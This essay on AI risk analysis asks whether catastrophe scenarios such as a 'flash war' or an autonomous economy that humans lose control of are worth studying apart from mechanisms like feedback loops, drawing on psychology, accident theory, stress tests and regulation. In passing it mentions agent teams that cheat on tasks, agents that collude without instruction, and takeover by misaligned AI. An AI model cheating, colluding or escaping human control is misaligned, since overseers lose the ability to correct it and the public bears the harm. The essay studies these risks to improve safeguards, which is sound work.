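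For both scenarios, the most valuable safeguard is probably one that keeps people able to take over. Hammond and colleagues list "rigidity and mistaken commitments" among the dangers of AI agents, and suggest keeping humans in the loop and limiting agents' power to make commitments. A military could refuse to let machines launch weapons that nobody can recall. A power company could have its staff run the grid by hand for a few days each year, to keep up their skills and check that they can still do it. Neither measure would remove the pressure to delegate, so competitors would have to adopt the same measures.

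Removing one branch can also make another more likely. A dead hand, for example, would ease the pressure on leaders to launch on a doubtful warning, but it could itself launch by accident.

Safeguards can share a weakness too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a wrong setting in a calibration procedure, which can make several relief valves fail together. If armies, exchanges and power companies all used the same AI monitor to decide when to halt their systems, one flaw in it could disable the safeguards in both scenarios.

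## Whether scenarios should be analysed apart from their mechanisms

Researchers can study feedback loops, copying, false alarms and competitive pressure without mentioning a flash war. If they knew what sets off each mechanism, how strong it is and what stops it, would they still learn anything from analysing whole scenarios?

In principle, someone who knew every mechanism, including how each one changes the strength of all the others, could calculate any scenario, so analysing scenarios separately would add nothing. In practice, ten mechanisms can combine in 1,013 ways, counting every group of two or more, and nobody will study them all. The question is then whether writing out catastrophes is a good way to choose which combinations to study.

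### The case for mechanisms

Hammond and colleagues prefer to study mechanisms. They call earlier catastrophe stories "illuminating" but want examples "at a more modest scale", taken from real events and experiments where possible.

The main advantage of studying mechanisms is that researchers can test them repeatedly, which they can't do with a war. Anyone with the budget can repeat Vaid's experiments on cheating with a different model. Mechanisms also recur, so work on one may be useful in several places. For example, a rule that pauses a loop before it grows could help with booksellers' programs, share trading and perhaps ships' defences.

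Knowing the mechanism also makes it clearer where to intervene. A sensor error starts the war in "Automated Warfare", but a hacked warning system or a misread manoeuvre could start the same war. Better sensors might not prevent either of these, though a reader might conclude from the story that they are what armies need.

Mechanisms don't transfer as reliably as this case suggests. Cheating spread widely through Vaid's networks on one programming problem and not at all on another. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in Payne's games when it faced a deadline, and Lin-Greenberg's officers responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crew. The loop gain of a stock market is therefore weak evidence about the loop gain between two navies. To estimate the latter, researchers have to specify who is involved, what each side can see and what it stands to lose, and those details make up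 most of a scenario.

Hammond and colleagues seem to accept part of this. They list the Flash Crash under both network effects and destabilising dynamics, and they recommend open-ended simulations, along with studies of how well simulations match real deployments.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

The best-known argument against scenarios comes from psychology. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average probability of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations.

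Those answers can't both be right, because every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations break down. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy in a 1983 paper. In the paper's most famous example, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. When they asked 142 students which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The extra detail fits the description, and people tend to judge how probable a story is by how well its parts fit together.

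Catastrophe scenarios are full of details that make them more convincing but less probable. In "Automated Warfare", a new technology makes attacks faster and stealthier, which explains why military leaders become afraid enough to automate retaliation. The leaders could have automated it without the new technology, so including that detail makes the story less probable. Even if each step in a ten-step story is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has only an 11% chance of happening.

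Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people made the error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A planner might therefore do better to ask how many out of 100 serious naval crises would lead automatic defences to fire on each other.

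People also make the opposite mistake when an outcome could happen in many ways. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice of bets on drawing red marbles:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red once from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, which is the reverse of the correct order. They overrated a chain of likely steps and underrated a collection of unlikely alternatives. A sceptic who shows that one catastrophe story is far-fetched can likewise underrate the chance of the catastrophe, because it could also happen in other ways.

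Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about AI. They list five routes to catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of power. They argue that the five rest on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. If each route had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 14%.

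The five are not fully independent, though. Misuse and preventive war both depend on AI giving its owner a decisive advantage, or on rivals believing it would, so someone who doubts this should lower both estimates. The psychological evidence is a good reason to distrust how likely a story feels, but it doesn't show that writing the story was useless.

### Accidents that no single part explains

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave one of the strongest arguments for studying whole systems. He thought some systems would have accidents however good their parts were. In these systems, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned ("interactive complexity"), and one event follows another so quickly that there is no slack for recovery ("tight coupling").

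Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened as it should and then stuck open, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. All this took 13 seconds. Each fault was of a familiar kind, but it took the operators more than two hours to work out that the relief valve was open.

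A flash war would probably involve a complex, tightly coupled system. An autonomous economy would be just as complex but loosely coupled for most of its history, so people would have years to notice a problem.

Perrow also thought that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled has to be run in two incompatible ways. Its complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, as Petrov did when he doubted his screen, while its tight coupling requires strict rules fixed in advance, like the five-second pause that stopped trading in E-minis. Other researchers replied that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers, combine the two through constant training.

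Perrow's theory is also a problem for scenario writers, because if nobody can foresee how the parts will interact, they can't either. Scott Sagan describes an example in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his study of accidents with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

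No planner would have written that story, but a drill that rang the alarm at every base could have exposed the bad wiring. A test at Duluth alone would have found nothing wrong. Scenarios may be useful less for predicting events than for giving people a reason to run the whole system at once.

### Severity and rehearsal

The feedback loop that raised the price of a fly textbook to $23 million has the same mathematics as a military escalation, but a seller ended the pricing loop by typing in a new price, whereas the escalation could kill millions of people. The outcomes differ because of what the loop controls and whether anyone can undo the result, so an analyst who studied only the loop would miss the difference.

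Judging how bad an outcome would be doesn't always require a full scenario, since missiles obviously do more damage than prices. A scenario is more useful for showing how the harm caused by a remedy changes over time. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) adds detail to the ending of the production web story. Because people depend on the automated companies by then, even an orderly shutdown brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. An analyst who studied only the mechanism might recommend an off switch, but the story shows that a switch is of little help once using it would do so much harm.

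Remedies can also interfere with each other. Breeden points out that patching, the obvious answer to a software vulnerability, can itself cause disruption, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. She wants authorities to treat disruption at many firms at once as more likely than before, to test for it and to be better prepared to coordinate afterwards. One option she raises is a system that lets one bank take over another's basic functions, as in the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. To think of such a system, planners have to imagine a day when several banks are down and customers still need cash, which they are unlikely to do by studying how one bank's software fails.

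### Who causes a catastrophe, and how it unfolds

Critch and Russell try to classify whole catastrophes. They sort large-scale harm from AI by accountability, using a series of yes-or-no questions about whether one group created the AI and whether that group expected a major impact on society, expected a substantial risk, intended harm, and was acting for a state. The answers lead to six types, from harm that nobody in particular is responsible for to harm from AI that a state uses as a weapon.

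The questions cover every case, but Critch and Russell admit that this alone does not make them useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. They think a classification is worth having only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

The flash war is a good test of Critch and Russell's taxonomy. If its first question is asked about one army's system, that army is clearly responsible, and the answers lead to the category of state weapons. If the question is asked about the exchange between two armies, no single group created the whole, so the scenario falls under diffuse responsibility, where they put the Flash Crash. Both answers are useful, because the first points to rules for each army and the second to agreements between armies. But an analyst who didn't first decide whether to look at a system or the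 whole scenario would get only one of them.

Critch and Russell also use stories to find mechanisms. They begin with a small story in which employers use a free algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. The rejected applicants struggle to find work, and some turn to theft. Police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the algorithm learns from the arrests. Critch and Russell then ask whether all of humanity could lose power in a similar way, which leads them to the production web.

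In the scenario, the web of automated companies grows partly because they prefer to trade with each other, since automated companies close deals faster. Researchers can measure this preference, so the speculative story has led to a modest, testable claim. The shopping assistants in Microsoft's simulated market already showed a related bias when they accepted the first offer to arrive.

Other classifications use different features. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Critch and Russell don't ask whether people help cause the catastrophe, or how many do, and don't explicitly consider human extinction.

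In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) sorts catastrophes by how they unfold. She calls a risk "decisive" if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI, and "accumulative" if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her main example, set in 2040, AI has automated away nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed public trust, and cheap connected devices have left infrastructure open to attack. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

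The flash war fits the accumulative pattern rather well, although one might expect it to be decisive, because years of quiet delegation come before the trigger. The autonomous economy also builds up gradually, but people could lose control without any trigger or collapse. How quickly a scenario ends is therefore a poor guide to when a government should act, since in both scenarios the best opportunities come years before anything looks like an emergency.

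For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, many bodies would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. This difference supports analysing scenarios apart from their mechanisms, since two catastrophes could share mechanisms such as feedback loops and still need different institutions.

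Kasirzadeh's replies to objections are less convincing. One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but societies recovered from it, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is realistic and that monitoring could detect when society nears a critical threshold. However, she leaves it to other work to find those thresholds, and until they are found, monitoring can't show whether society is near one. Her 2040 story also has many steps, so it may be less likely than it feels.

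### Stress tests and storylines

Bank regulators use both kinds of analysis. They set rules for particular risks, such as a limit on how much a bank may lend to one customer, and they also run stress tests. In a stress test, the regulator writes a scenario, perhaps a deep recession with a fall in house prices. Each bank works out its losses, and the regulator checks whether it would have enough capital left. Nobody has to estimate how likely the recession is. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) concluded from that year's test that British banks could keep supporting the economy even if conditions were much worse than expected.

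Testing firms one at a time can miss the effect they have on each other. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise £1 billion in a crisis by selling bonds, but the market can absorb only £3 billion. Any one of the plans would work alone, but all ten can't work at once. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* therefore describes a separate exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario, which covers a particular market or the whole financial system. Breeden says the Bank has run such simulations over several rounds, in which firms learn what the others have done and respond. A test of AI agents would need something close to this.

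A firm can pass a stress test and still fail soon afterwards if the real crisis differs from the scenario. Ireland's two largest banks passed a Europe-wide test in July 2010. By November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

Climate scientists face a problem closer to the one with AI. They are fairly confident that the world is warming, but much less sure how the winds and storms over a particular region will change. Averaging many models can blur together quite different futures. As an alternative, Theodore Shepherd and colleagues (2018) proposed "storylines", which are physically consistent accounts of how a past event unfolded or how a future one could, with no probability attached. For instance, scientists might simulate a past storm over a warmer sea. City planners can then assess whether their flood defences would hold.

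Shepherd and colleagues argue that this makes risks easier to grasp, lets planners work backwards from a particular weakness and guards against false precision. AI scenarios could offer the same benefits, but a storm in a climate model has to obey physics, while the writer of an AI scenario can make generals and companies do whatever the plot requires. Richardson's equations described real arms races badly, and economists can't yet say how much human control slows a company down. Wargames and experiments with agents limit what a writer can plausibly claim, but much less than physics limits a climate model.

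### Three ways to look for failures

Engineers' methods for analysing failures differ in where they start. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military adopted in 1949, starts with the parts. Engineers list every component, every way it could fail and what would happen next. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three. A false missile warning might score 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, but a flickering display could also score 2 × 10 × 5 = 100, so the score can fail to distinguish a catastrophe from a nuisance.

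FMEA is also of little use when no part fails. Both booksellers' programs, for example, did what their owners wanted. Fault trees can show how faultless parts combine, but they handle loops poorly.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyse accidents, including those in which every part works. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The sensors and the software both met their specifications.

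An analyst using STPA first names the losses to avoid and draws a map of who controls what, and with what information. For every command on the map, the analyst then asks whether there would be danger if:

- nobody gave it when it was needed;
- somebody gave it when it wasn't;
- it came too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stopped too soon or went on too long.

The last step is to write scenarios that explain how each dangerous case could come about. On a warship, an order to cease fire could come too late because the captain's screen shows incoming missiles but not that the ship's own system fired first. In an AI-run company, the board might approve a plan based on an outdated report.

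| Method | Starting point | What it could find in a flash war | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part's possible failures | A radar that reports a missile that isn't there | Two faultless systems that provoke each other |
| Fault tree | The outcome to avoid | Combinations of known causes that would start the war | Feedback between causes, and causes nobody listed |
| STPA | Who controls what, and what they can see | A ceasefire order that comes too late | How likely any of this is |
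| Stress test | A severe event | Whether people could stop the exchange in time | Events that nobody thought to test |
| Storyline | One consistent course of events | How a particular crisis could grow | Other ways it could happen |

Engineers would not expect any one method in this table to replace the others. STPA is the most relevant to the dispute because it derives its scenarios from an analysis of control rather than from what a writer finds dramatic.

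### What officials ask for

Developers of advanced AI can meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes writing scenarios. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers identify a model's "systemic risks" and write a scenario for each one. They then analyse each risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and start again. METR's template, *Safety and Security Framework*, includes sample scenarios that developers can adapt.

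The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, lists the risks the Code names: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers assess these risks one model at a time, though the Code asks them to consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Two companies could therefore each write excellent scenarios about their own models without either covering how the models respond to each other. The AI Act also exempts purely military systems, so it would not require anyone to examine a flash war.

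The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. For example, agents may reinforce a shared false belief or collude without being instructed to. An earlier report, announced in the Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, covers the simpler case in which one organisation controls all the agents. The institute warns that even then, agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

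*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from researchers at MIT, is organised mainly by type of risk. It collects risks from many earlier classifications, including Critch and Russell's. A later version added a category for multi-agent risks, covering conflict, collusion and cascading failures. Analysts can use the database to check whether they have missed a risk, but it doesn't show which risks are likely to occur together.

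The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society. It also considers several futures, such as AI progress slowing down or carrying on before 2030, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026). These scenarios describe how capable AI becomes, and a flash war could happen in any of them. The report recommends risk management practices including threat modelling, tests of dangerous capabilities and incident reporting, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Threat modelling, in which analysts work out how a harm could happen, is the closest of these to a scenario.

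Financial regulators have come closest to a stress test for AI. British MPs wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specifically for shocks AI might cause. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, replied that the Bank was already using scenarios to explore how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) had reported in March that the Bank might include the results in its stress tests of banks, to account for a wave of loan defaults after job losses.

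Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that in October the Bank of England was considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide scenario, but had not decided. The exercise already under way, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which could happen without any AI agent making a trade.

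The Bank simulates herding by AI agents in a separate project. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a market in which some portfolio managers are language models and others follow fixed rules. The Bank therefore has a scenario programme for studying how badly an AI shock could hurt the economy, and a mechanism programme for studying when agents act together. It could connect them by putting the simulated managers through a system-wide scenario to see whether they make the shock worse.

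### Scenarios as tests of a list

A middle position uses scenarios to test a list of mechanisms. An analyst writes out a catastrophe and asks what would produce each step. If the listed mechanisms explain every step, the scenario has added no new mechanism, though it may have shown that some of them occur together. If they leave a step unexplained, either the list is incomplete or the step has no plausible cause.

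Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors fit the flash war better than the autonomous economy. In the flash war, destabilising dynamics cover the escalation, commitment problems cover weapons that nobody can recall, and security covers a hacked warning system. For the autonomous economy, the list includes selection pressures, but none of the seven factors clearly covers closure or the gradual loss of people's skills and bargaining power. The omission may be deliberate, since Hammond and colleagues concentrate on interactions between agents and on technical questions. Still, anyone using the list to study how people could lose control of an economy would need to add to it.

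Readers can also use the test to find parts of a scenario that its mechanisms don't explain. For example, no mechanism on any list produces the versatile robots in Critch's production web, so readers know to look for separate evidence for them.

This position could be wrong in two ways. The first is that scenarios might be unnecessary. To test this, researchers could fix a list of mechanisms now, collect new failures from simulations and real deployments over the next few years, and have people who didn't write the list try to explain the failures with it. If they could explain all of 60 failures, and the 60 were a fair sample, the true share of unexplained failures would probably be below 5%. If writing scenarios had also not changed anyone's choice of safeguards in that time, the effort would be hard to justify.

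Alternatively, scenarios might contain something that no list can capture. Suppose experiments show that 20% of false alarms lead to an automatic response, and that half of those responses escalate. The list then predicts escalation after 10% of false alarms. If escalation follows 30% of false alarms in a full simulation, the researchers have missed a relationship, perhaps that an alarm on one side puts the other side on alert. They could keep the middle position by adding that relationship to the list. If predictions kept failing after many additions, whole scenarios would need their own science.

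Neither experiment would settle the matter for the worst cases, because researchers can collect only small failures, such as a lost sale, a crashed market or a team of agents that cheats. Some mechanisms, including closure, may appear only at the scale of a whole economy or a war. A simulated market of a few hundred agents has no mines or power stations to run, so a list of mechanisms could pass every test researchers can set and still omit closure.
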